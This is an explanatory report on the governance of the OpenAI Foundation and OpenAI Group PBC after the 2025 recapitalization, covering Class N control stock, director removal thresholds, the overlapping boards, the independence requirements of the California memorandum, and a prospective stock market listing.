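# Shared Directors of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC

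## OpenAI's two corporations and the 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, consists of two corporations. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, mainly by choosing its board of directors. OpenAI Group is the for-profit company that builds and sells OpenAI's AI models. Most of the people the Foundation has chosen are its own directors, so the two boards are largely the same. This arrangement dates from 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed a restructuring that it calls its recapitalization. Until then, the nonprofit's board alone had governed all of OpenAI.

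The two corporations have the same stated purpose, which OpenAI calls its mission: to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The corporations differ in whose interests their directors have to serve.

### Charities, companies and the people who supervise them

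A corporation can own property and sign contracts in its own name, but people have to make its decisions, and the law gives the final say to a board of directors. The board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest transactions, and supervises the managers, who run the business day to day. Each director owes the corporation a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty toward it.

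Stockholders own an ordinary business corporation, elect its directors, and can sue on its behalf if the directors breach their duties to it. A nonprofit may charge for its services, run a surplus and hold shares in a business, but its money must go to the purpose written in its charter, and nobody has a personal claim on it. Because a nonprofit has no owners, it has no stockholders to supervise its directors, and the members of the public a charity exists to benefit generally have no right to sue. US states therefore give that role to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate a charity and take its directors to court.

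OpenAI dealt with two attorneys general, Delaware's and California's, because both the state that charters a charity and the state where it keeps its assets have an interest in it. OpenAI's tax return for 2024 lists Delaware as the nonprofit's legal domicile and San Francisco as its address. The extent of California's authority is less settled. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, set aside the company's arguments on this point, citing the "productive cooperation" then under way.

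OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with stockholders and a charter that names a public benefit it must pursue alongside profit. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit, which for OpenAI Group is the mission. The form is fairly common, and OpenAI (2025) cited its competitors Anthropic and xAI and the clothing company Patagonia as examples. The statute does not assign weights to the three interests, so a board that leans toward the public benefit and one that leans toward the stockholders may both comply.

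### From one nonprofit to a controlled company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab with no products or revenue. Its founders worried that Google, which answers to stockholders, would build AGI first, and their founding announcement promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Donors gave $137 million in cash, according to OpenAI (2024), and cloud companies contributed computing credits.

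That was soon far too little. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. By 2019 OpenAI had estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, more than any lab would raise in donations.

In March 2019 the OpenAI nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any return beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and every investor and employee signed papers accepting that OpenAI's principles came ahead of their own financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote where the investors'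 interests and the mission might conflict. The subsidiary raised just over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

This structure had one board with one duty. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Congress in May 2023 that each director had to act to further the nonprofit's mission, and that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors." The board used its authority over the business in November 2023 to dismiss Altman, though he returned within days.

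By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to end the arrangement. Its plan of 27 December 2024 would have turned the subsidiary into a PBC that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would have received shares in the PBC and hired its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed the change to raise capital, because investors wanted conventional stock. It later told California's attorney general that many investors had stayed out of its recent funding rounds because of the structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. In the December announcement, OpenAI also complained that the existing structure did not let directors give direct weight to what investors stood to gain or lose, a complaint that bears directly on the present boards.

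The plan's opponents saw that inability as the purpose of having a nonprofit in charge. In April 2025 a group of legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees sent the two attorneys general an open letter. Not for Private Gain (2025) argued that the plan would replace a duty to the public, which the attorneys general could enforce, with a duty to weigh profit, which stockholders could enforce. It said that directors of a PBC may weigh its public benefit but owe no fiduciary duty that the public, or anyone acting for the public, could enforce in court. A coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general that month. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owned a competing AI company, was already suing.

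On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, reversing part of its December plan. Its chair, Bret Taylor, attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and with the offices of both attorneys general. The financial half of the plan remained nearly intact. The subsidiary would still become a PBC, and Altman told employees that the profit caps would be replaced by "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock." Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* noted the hint about the caps on the day of the announcement.

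Negotiations continued for five more months, during which Not for Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions secured by the two attorneys general. The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, and the caps were removed.

The overlap between the boards followed from OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in control. The December plan would probably have produced less of it. Not for Private Gain, in a later update, described that first proposal as a typical PBC and "an entirely separate nonprofit" devoted to philanthropy. The nonprofit would have held a large block of shares but had no say over the business, so it would have had little reason to put its own directors in charge of the company.

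### Who owns OpenAI Group

At closing, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, and a joint statement from OpenAI and Microsoft valued Microsoft's at about $135 billion. Both figures imply a company worth around $500 billion. Under the same deal, Microsoft also kept its access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 (Fortune, 2025).

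The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to obtain more shares. It will get these shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it will get more of them the further the price is above that threshold. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares are involved, and PitchBook (2026) complained that investors therefore cannot work out how much the warrant would dilute their holdings.

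OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether 26% plus a warrant was a fair price for what the nonprofit gave up. The old caps had entitled the nonprofit to all returns above a certain level, which could have been most of the company's value if OpenAI built AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* summarized the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a transaction at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. OpenAI responds that independent financial advisers counseled the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. That board also controlled the subsidiary on the other side of the exchange, although its members still had to serve only the nonprofit's purpose at the time.

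The most recent valuation comes from the Foundation's tax filing for 2025, which The New York Times obtained and described on 1 December 2026, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with about $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI Group and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, presumably the warrant. The total of $167 billion made it the largest US charity by estimated assets, and that total has almost certainly grown with OpenAI's valuation during 2026. The Foundation's stake was 26% on the day of closing, and any stock that OpenAI Group has sold to new investors since then reduces that percentage, even if a higher share price makes the holding worth more.

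Despite its name, the Foundation is not a "private foundation" under US tax law. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law at UCLA, explained in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* how it continues to qualify as a public charity. The classification matters because the tax code generally penalizes a private foundation that, together with its insiders, holds more than 20% of a business's voting stock.

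Although the Foundation owns only 26% of OpenAI Group, it controls the company because it alone holds Class N stock, which carries the sole right to elect the company's directors. The other investors own about 74% and have no vote in that election. ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had taken the first formal step toward a possible stock market listing, which may soon greatly increase the number of these investors.

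### Two boards with mostly the same members

Interlocking directors sit on the boards of two corporations at once. In the United States, the term most often comes up in antitrust law. Section 8 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids one person to serve as a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size, because a shared director could pass secrets between them or help them avoid competing. Eric Schmidt, then Google's CEO, left Apple's board in 2009 as the two companies moved into each other's markets and federal regulators looked into the overlap. A Microsoft executive on OpenAI's board might raise the same concern, because Microsoft also sells AI products. Microsoft has held only a non-voting observer seat there, which it gave up in July 2024 after less than a year.

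The Foundation makes grants and supervises OpenAI Group, which sells AI services. The two do not compete, so the antitrust rule has little to do with their shared directors. The concern is loyalty, because a director who serves both corporations may face decisions that help one and harm the other.

Parent companies routinely fill the boards of their subsidiaries with their own directors and executives. This rarely causes trouble when the parent owns all of the subsidiary's stock, because every dollar the subsidiary gains or loses is the parent's. Unless the subsidiary is close to insolvency and its creditors might not be repaid, there is hardly anyone whose interests the shared directors could neglect.

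The Foundation controls OpenAI Group, but outsiders own most of it. Suppose OpenAI Group's board is considering whether to offer a powerful model free of charge in poor countries, at a loss of $1 billion. The Foundation's directors could favor this because it spreads the benefits of AI, which is their charity's purpose. As directors of OpenAI Group, the same people would have to weigh it against the financial interests of the stockholders, and stockholders other than the Foundation would bear about $740 million of the loss. (Safety and security decisions follow a different rule, which the attorneys general negotiated.) The old board never had to weigh stockholders' interests in this way and, by OpenAI's own account in December 2024, was not able to.

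The 2019 rules do not cover this kind of conflict either. When some directors had personal money in the business, those rules left the decision to directors who had none. A shared director may own no stock in OpenAI Group and still owe duties to both corporations, and when nearly all of the Foundation's directors are in that position, few are left to decide. At closing, OpenAI deliberately put all but one of the Foundation's directors on the company's board, so that the mission and commercial success would "advance together" and, in its words, "to avoid fragmented governance."

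## The Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors

The Foundation chooses OpenAI Group's board through its Class N stock. The rules for this stock are in the company's certificate of incorporation, or charter, which Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* made public. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or California memorandum, is an agreement that set the attorney general's conditions for not opposing the recapitalization. It covers much of the same material as the charter.

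### Votes without ownership

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on the company's value and a vote for its directors. Companies can separate the two by issuing classes of stock with different rights. Technology company founders, for example, often keep shares with ten votes each so they can sell most of the company without losing control.

The Foundation has a majority of the votes in director elections as long as it owns one share of Class N stock, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a study by two legal scholars at Harvard. There may be only one Class N share. Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that the certificate authorizes 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock, which would be consistent with a single Class N share added to a round number of other shares.

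A majority of the votes is normally enough to fill every seat, because Delaware corporations elect each director separately unless their charters provide otherwise. Other stock may also carry votes for directors, since the California memorandum contains an exception for Class B common stock that would be unnecessary if Class B had no such vote. But those votes could not change the result, which is presumably why the memorandum calls the Foundation's power of appointment "sole."

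The Foundation's 26% stake consists of ordinary stock and is separate from its power to appoint and remove directors, so the Foundation could sell the whole stake and still elect every director. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) warned investors about this possibility in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations.

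The Foundation could have an ordinary reason to sell shares, because almost all of its wealth is in OpenAI Group and it will eventually need cash if it wants to make large grants. But with each sale, it would bear a smaller share of the cost of its own decisions. If it sold all its shares, it would bear none of the $1 billion loss in the earlier example of a free model, and the directors it had appointed would still be running the company.

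Conversely, the Foundation could keep its ordinary stock and give up Class N. It would then be a large minority investor with no special say over the board. At closing, its stake was slightly smaller than Microsoft's.

OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit before it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In February 2025, a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board refused. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's leaders were then weighing new governance options, and that preserving some of the board's powers could help it resist hostile bids and overrule other investors. Class N stock serves both purposes, since someone who bought every ordinary share of OpenAI Group would own all of its value but could not choose its board.

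The stock protects the mission from investors, and it also protects the Foundation's directors, who choose their own successors. According to Fried and Reiter, the nonprofit's 2017 certificate makes the directors its only members and gives them the exclusive right to elect and remove one another, so neither investors nor the public have a vote.

### Appointing directors and removing them

The Foundation's board appoints company directors by its own vote and can remove them the same way. OpenAI says the Foundation can replace directors "at any time." The Foundation does not have to wait for an annual meeting or persuade any other stockholder.

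This is control at one remove. The old nonprofit board could dismiss Altman directly in 2023, but the chief executive now answers to OpenAI Group's board. If the Foundation wanted a new chief executive and the company's board refused, the Foundation would have to replace enough company directors to change the outcome. On a board of nine, that could mean as many as five. At present the two steps nearly collapse into one, since the shared directors could simply vote for the dismissal as directors of the company. (Critics argue that the same overlap leaves the Foundation's power with little meaning, because shared directors would be removing themselves.)

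Under the California memorandum, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint company directors but only "the power and authority" to remove them. Article V of the certificate also lets the other stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than one third of the board in any twelve-month period. In its summary on the day of closing, Obsolete reported that the nonprofit had sole authority over both appointments and removals, which is correct only for appointments.

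### What investors would need to remove a director

How hard removal is depends partly on whose shares count toward the two thirds, and published readings of Article V differ. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) took the threshold to be two thirds of all the company's stockholders, and treated the Foundation's 26% as an obstacle to removal. Fried and Reiter take it to be two thirds of the voting power that the Foundation does not hold. Their reading is more specific and probably right, although the practical result is almost the same given the stakes held at closing.

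If all the stock counts and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, the other stockholders hold the remaining 74%. Removal requires 66.7%, so holders of about 90% of the outside stock would have to agree. Microsoft, with roughly 27%, could prevent the removal by abstaining, because the remaining stockholders would have only about 47%.

If only the outside stock counts, the vote needed to remove a director falls to two thirds of 74%, or 49.3% of the company. The Foundation's own shares then no longer make removal harder. Microsoft can still block a removal alone, because employees and the other investors hold only 47%, just over two points short. With Microsoft's support, a removal would need slightly less than half of their stock, compared with about 84% on the first reading.

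That two-point margin has probably disappeared. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not for Private Gain calculates that the Foundation's stake would have fallen to about 22.3% if the company issued new stock for the entire sum. On the same assumption, if Microsoft bought none of the new stock, its stake would have fallen to about 23.1% and everyone else's combined stake would have risen to about 54.6%. The table compares the stakes before and after the fundraising.

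| Date and stock that counts | Outside stock needed for removal | Could Microsoft block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing, all stock | About 90% | Yes |
| Closing, outside stock only | About 67% | Yes |
| After March 2026, all stock | About 86% | Yes |
| After March 2026, outside stock only | About 67% | No |

Even in the last case, a removal without Microsoft's support would require about 95% of the stock held by everyone else. If Fried and Reiter's reading is right, Microsoft no longer has a strict veto, but other investors would find it very hard to act without its support.

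These figures assume that every ordinary share carries one vote. That is a reasonable working assumption, since OpenAI describes all equity holders as owning the same type of stock. But the certificate also authorizes about 5.5 billion shares of preferred stock in several series, and the percentages would change if some series carried more votes than others, or none.

The second limit is the number of seats. Fried and Reiter explain that the one third is calculated from the board's full size, including vacant seats, so investors cannot increase their relative power by waiting for directors to leave. On a full board of seven, one third is 2.33, so investors could remove two directors in twelve months. On a board of nine, the size of OpenAI Group's board since July 2026, they could remove three.

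After one round of removals by investors, a majority of the original directors would remain, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. Investors would need three successful rounds over at least two years to remove all nine original directors. With a board of seven, they would need four rounds over three years. In both cases, the Foundation would have appointed every director on the final board.

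If investors voted to remove a shared director from OpenAI Group's board, that person would stay on the Foundation's board, because only that board can remove a Foundation director. The person would then help choose their own replacement at OpenAI Group.

Fried and Reiter conclude that the investors' power has "little bite," because the threshold is high and the Foundation can replace anyone the investors dismiss. Not for Private Gain was more worried, arguing in a 2025 statement that investors could use the power against directors they considered too devoted to the mission, and that any such power weakens the nonprofit's control.

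Fried and Reiter have the better case on the arithmetic, at least where the Foundation is willing to resist. Investors can vote to dismiss a particular director, and the prospect of public dismissal might influence some people before any vote. But investors cannot install a director who prefers their interests, so a Foundation board that wanted to keep a majority committed to the mission could do so indefinitely.

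Anthropic gives its investors a stronger remedy than OpenAI Group does. At both companies, people whom investors did not choose can put the mission ahead of profit. But a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can dismiss those people, under a provision that Anthropic calls a failsafe and has not published in full. OpenAI Group's investors can remove individual directors but cannot end the Foundation's right to appoint their replacements.

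### Company actions that need the Foundation's approval

A right to appoint directors is worth little if the company can change the rules around it. The directors might create a new class of stock with more votes than Class N, for instance, or merge OpenAI Group into another corporation with a different charter. For as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, the company therefore needs its written approval before it can do any of six things. The California memorandum lists them, partly in the words of the certificate:

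1. Amend the company's corporate governance guidelines.
2. Amend the article of the charter that contains the mission.
3. Agree to or complete a "Deemed Liquidation Event," a term that startup charters typically use for a merger or sale of the company, or sell material assets of the company and its subsidiaries taken as a whole.
4. Issue more Class N stock.
5. Issue or create any other stock that can vote for directors. Creating more Class B stock is exempt, and so is issuing it in an acquisition or similar transaction.
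6. Change the charter or bylaws, including through a merger, in a way that would disproportionately harm the rights of the Class N holder.

Most of the list protects the Foundation's control. Items 4 and 5 prevent the company from diluting the Foundation's votes, with the partial exception for Class B stock. According to Fried and Reiter, the Foundation keeps a majority of the votes regardless, so even a large acquisition paid for in Class B stock should not end its control of the board.

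The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows why item 6 matters. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of 11 on which nine directors would choose their own successors and protect the company's social mission. Unilever owned all the stock but could not remove them. The arrangement held, with some strain, until a dispute over sales in Israel and the territories it controls led to years of litigation. Unilever then spun off its ice cream business, and the new owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, got around the directors' protection by amending the bylaws.

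According to Fried and Reiter, Magnum first imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit, which disqualified the chair and two other directors. It also changed the bylaws to require directors to sign its code of business integrity, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By early 2026 only the owner's two appointees were left. The former directors are contesting the changes, and a court may still overturn them.

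Nobody could easily do the same to the Foundation. A bylaw that disqualified the Foundation's chosen directors would weaken its right to appoint them, so it would probably need the Foundation's approval under item 6. If OpenAI Group put the qualifications in its governance guidelines instead, item 1 would apply. Unlike Ben & Jerry's directors, who had protected seats at a company whose rules someone else could rewrite, the Foundation can also veto changes to the rules.

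The list includes few ordinary business decisions. OpenAI Group can set its budget, hire a chief executive, price its products, sign a military contract or lobby against a bill without the Foundation's approval. It can also raise very large sums by selling stock that does not vote for directors. Safety and security are an exception, because a committee of the Foundation's board has a separate right to approve the company's actions in those areas. If the Foundation dislikes a business decision, its remedy is to replace the directors.

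Delaware law may also limit how the Foundation uses its vetoes. Courts there can hold a controlling stockholder to fiduciary duties when it blocks a board decision, so an investor might argue that the Foundation had vetoed a lucrative merger unfairly. Fried and Reiter do not expect these duties to restrain the Foundation much. The charter puts the mission first on safety and security matters, and on other matters the law for public benefit corporations lets the mission outweigh profit.

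As of September 2026, Not for Private Gain had seen no public sign that OpenAI Group had taken any of the six actions without the Foundation's approval. This is weak evidence of compliance, because the Foundation has no general obligation to publish its approvals. Not for Private Gain has asked the Foundation to publish any approvals that a stock market listing requires.

### Giving up the Class N stock

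The appointment power and all six approvals last only while the Foundation holds Class N stock. Under the California memorandum, the Foundation's board decides when, "if ever," to give up that stock. Neither the company, nor Microsoft, nor a majority of the other investors can force the Foundation to surrender it.

The Foundation would not need the attorney general's consent to give up control of the company, though it has promised 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to a charter amendment that materially weakens its Class N rights. The Foundation's directors would have to believe that giving up control served the mission, because they owe their loyalty to that mission. Nearly all of them also direct the company they would be deciding whether to release.

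A buyer who wanted OpenAI Group would therefore have to deal with the Foundation's board first. In its account of Musk's bid, Fortune noted that the nonprofit's directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, had no duty to accept the best offer and answered only to the founding mission. The same reasoning would apply to a bid for control today. The directors could reject a buyer with little interest in safety, but also one who might run the company better than they do.

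### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees in August 2026 that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner, according to a CNBC report that Not for Private Gain cites. OpenAI had taken its first step toward a listing two months earlier. Not for Private Gain found no amendments to OpenAI Group's charter as of September.

Selling shares to the public would not in itself affect the Foundation's control. New investors would buy ordinary stock, and the Foundation's percentage would fall again, but Class N would still carry a majority of the votes for directors. A stock exchange would probably classify OpenAI Group as a "controlled company," meaning that one holder has more than half of the votes for the board. Exchanges usually require a majority of independent directors but exempt controlled companies. The California memorandum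 requires OpenAI Group to have that majority anyway.

The legal work around a listing could put the Foundation's powers at risk. Companies usually adopt a new charter when they go public, because they convert early investors' preferred stock into common stock and simplify their share classes. Bankers and large investors might press OpenAI Group to weaken the Class N powers at the same time. This would require the Foundation's written approval, but the Foundation's board could agree. Not for Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that the Class N powers will survive.

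It is less clear whether the Foundation has to approve the offering at all, because a public offering is not one of the six actions. The company could apparently sell new shares without written approval if they carried no vote for directors. If they did carry one, item 5 would seem to apply, because its exception for issuing Class B covers only acquisitions and similar transactions. This matters little in practice for now, since the directors who approve an offering for the company would include nearly everyone who could veto it for the Foundation.

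A public listing would have more effect on the investors' power to remove directors. On Fried and Reiter's reading, removal takes two thirds of the outside voting power, so not voting has the same effect as voting against removal. Many small investors in public companies never vote. If the holders of 30% of the outside stock didn't vote, removal would need about 95% of the rest. A public market would also let an activist fund build a large stake and campaign openly against a director, which is difficult while the stock is privately held. Such a campaign could embarrass the Foundation's appointees but could not replace them with the fund's candidates.

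EyesOnOpenAI thinks investors may not understand what they are buying. In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees stock offerings, the coalition asked for full disclosure of OpenAI's governance risks and their possible financial consequences. In their July article, Aguilar and Bracy urged the SEC to pause the offering or attach conditions to it until OpenAI complies. At the time, the SEC was proposing to reduce disclosure requirements for higher-valued offerings, which would include OpenAI's at a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

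The request for disclosure is modest and well suited to the SEC's role. The agency reviews whether a company has told investors what they need to know and leaves them to judge the company's governance. It could require OpenAI to explain that the Foundation may sell its shares and still keep control, or to disclose how Article V counts votes. It would have no obvious basis for requiring OpenAI to let ordinary stockholders vote for the board.

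Public investors own shares in Hershey, the American chocolate maker, even though a charitable trust that supports a children's school holds roughly 80% of the voting power and chooses the board. Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's investors should take little comfort from this. Hershey's profits pay for the school, so the trustees want much the same thing as the other stockholders. The OpenAI Foundation also benefits when OpenAI Group prospers, but its purpose is to make AGI benefit everyone, and its directors may someday conclude that the company should give up a profitable product to achieve that.

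## Who sits on both boards and who counts as independent

The Foundation's board can appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors. How it uses that power depends on who its members are and, in part, on their other business interests. In late October 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors, nine of whom made up the entire board of OpenAI Group.

### Membership since the recapitalization

The Foundation had nine directors when the recapitalization closed, according to the list in Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. Eight of them also sat on OpenAI Group's board: Bret Taylor, Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Larry Summers. The ninth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

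Summers, a former president of Harvard, left three weeks later. *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025) reported that Summers was withdrawing from public roles. No new director arrived until July 2026, when David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards. In September, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's board.

| Date | Change | Foundation directors | Shared directors |
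|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Recapitalization closes | 9 | 8 |
| 19 November 2025 | Summers leaves both boards | 8 | 7 |
| 21 July 2026 | Vélez and Vince join both boards | 10 | 9 |
| 9 September 2026 | Christiano joins the Foundation's board | 11 | 9 |

The count was still eleven and nine in late October, when critics of OpenAI published the *OpenAI Report Card*, a review of the company's first year under the California memorandum.

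Taylor chairs both boards. A chair normally sets the agenda and runs the meetings, so if the Foundation's directors wanted to discuss replacing the company's board, that board's own chair would lead the discussion.

Five of the nine shared directors run companies: Altman, Vélez, Vince, Taylor and D'Angelo. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, runs the AI startup Sierra, and D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) describes the backgrounds of the other four. Ogunlesi founded Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm that BlackRock bought in 2024. Desmond-Hellmann is an oncologist who ran the Gates Foundation from 2014 to 2020. Nakasone is a retired general who led the National Security Agency, and Seligman was Sony's general counsel.

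Most of these directors joined OpenAI when it had a single board. D'Angelo is the only one left from the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023. Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Nakasone joined in 2024, and Ogunlesi in January 2025. The nonprofit's board was then responsible for the whole business. Not for Private Gain pointed out in November 2025 that OpenAI had not chosen these people for the narrower job of supervising a company's safety decisions.

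### The appointments of July 2026

Vélez founded Nubank, a digital bank with more than 135 million customers, most of them in Latin America. Vince has run BNY, one of the oldest American banks, since 2022. Before that he spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, including time as chief risk officer. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked their arrival to a possible stock market debut in 2027, and Quartz (2026) also reported it as part of the company's move toward a listing.

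The OpenAI Foundation did not mention a listing when it announced the appointments. Taylor said the two men's experience would help as OpenAI served more businesses and people around the world. The announcement also cited their charitable work. Vélez and his wife fund education and democratic governance in Latin America, and Vince sits on the boards of a New York hospital and an arts center.

Both men are obviously useful to a company about to sell shares to the public. Their value to a charity that supervises the safety of AI models is less obvious, although a former chief risk officer has some experience of turning down profitable business. The California memorandum does not require the company's directors to sit on the Foundation's board, so the Foundation could have appointed them to OpenAI Group alone. The Foundation would then have nine directors today, seven of them shared, and the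 company would have two directors with no role at the charity. OpenAI instead kept to the policy of overlapping boards that it had announced at closing.

### What "independent" can mean

On its page about its structure, OpenAI listed seven of the eight directors who remained after Summers left as independent, with Altman as the exception. Its critics argue that most of the board has compromising interests. The two sides are partly talking about different things, because people use the word "independent" for a director in any of three situations:

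- The director is not an employee or manager of OpenAI.
- The director has no business tie that could affect their judgment about OpenAI.
- The director sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's.

The next table shows how all three apply to the current directors. The information on business ties comes mainly from Not for Private Gain, which in September 2026 counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The *OpenAI Report Card* is the source for D'Angelo's stake in Cerebras, a maker of AI chips.

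| Director | Manager? | Business tie that critics cite | On OpenAI Group's board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Yes | Stakes in OpenAI's suppliers and partners | Yes |
| Taylor | No | Runs Sierra, which builds on OpenAI's models | Yes |
| D'Angelo | No | Runs Quora, a major customer; owns a stake in Cerebras | Yes |
| Ogunlesi | No | His firm is a partner in an AI data center fund | Yes |
| Vélez | No | Runs Nubank, a customer | Yes |
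| Vince | No | Runs BNY, a customer | Yes |
| Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone, Seligman | No | None listed | Yes |
| Kolter | No | None listed | No |
| Christiano | No | Joined after the count | No |

Neither Taylor nor Seligman works for OpenAI, but Taylor's own company depends on its models. Seligman is not among the six directors with commercial ties, but as a shared director she helps run the company that the Foundation relies on her to supervise. Christiano has no seat on the company's board, but he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That job ended more than five years ago, and few people would call it a compromising tie today, but it gave him inside knowledge of the company.

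Kolter and Christiano are the two directors most removed from OpenAI Group, so neither counts toward the independence of its board. OpenAI listed Kolter among its independent directors, which is accurate for the Foundation, but he cannot help OpenAI Group reach an independent majority because he is not one of its directors.

### Paragraphs 15 and 16 of the California memorandum

Paragraph 15 requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. The California Attorney General and OpenAI agreed that an independent director may not be an employee or a member of management, and must have no relationship or interest that "could compromise their judgment." OpenAI Group's own board decides whether a director has such a relationship or interest. Serving on the Foundation's board does not count against a director's independence.

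Altman is the only manager on the board, so the employment part of the definition excludes only him. Compliance therefore depends on the other directors' business ties. The board has nine directors, so a majority is five. If the board treated every tie counted in Not for Private Gain as compromising, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would be independent, two short of the requirement. OpenAI Group therefore complies only if its board has judged at least two of Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince independent. Before July, when the board had seven directors, the same three people would have been one short.

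The board may well have cleared all five directors, possibly for good reasons. The word "could" makes the standard sound strict, because a tie can disqualify a director even if it hasn't affected anyone's judgment. But the memorandum sets no limit on the size of a contract or shareholding, and it doesn't prevent directors from voting on their own independence. In November 2025, Not for Private Gain objected to letting the board decide who is independent and worried that it would read the standard too narrowly. In its September 2026 review, the group rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 15, but acknowledged that the company complies if independence only means not being a manager.

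Paragraph 16 requires OpenAI to have "robust" governance guidelines and conflict of interest policies. It also requires three committees of OpenAI Group's board, made up entirely of independent directors:

- **Audit & Risk.** An audit committee oversees a company's accounts and outside auditors. At many companies it also reviews contracts in which a director or executive has a personal interest.
- **Compensation.** This committee sets or recommends the pay of the chief executive and other senior managers.
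- **Nominating & Governance.** Such a committee normally proposes candidates for the board. At OpenAI Group it can only advise, since the Foundation makes the appointments.

Altman cannot sit on any of the three committees. If only the three directors without listed ties were eligible, they would probably have to staff every committee, because audit committees usually have at least three members.

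As of September 2026, Not for Private Gain had found no public confirmation that the committees exist or of who sits on them, and OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict of interest policy. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish this information, so its absence is not evidence of a breach. Without it, however, outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether a director with a stake in one supplier is reviewing a contract with another.

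### How a stock exchange would judge the same directors

If OpenAI Group listed its shares, it would also have to use its exchange's definition of independence. If the exchange treated it as a controlled company, the exchange would not require a majority of independent directors or independent compensation and nominating committees. A federal rule would still require a fully independent audit committee. Paragraphs 15 and 16 therefore require more of OpenAI Group than an exchange would.

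The exchanges are stricter in another respect, because they set numerical limits on payments. The New York Stock Exchange does not allow a company to call a director independent if the director works for another business that has exchanged payments with the company above a set limit in any of the last three years. The limit is $1 million or 2% of the other business's revenue, whichever is greater. Nasdaq, the other main American exchange, applies a similar rule to directors who are executives or controlling owners of the other business, but its limit is $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater.

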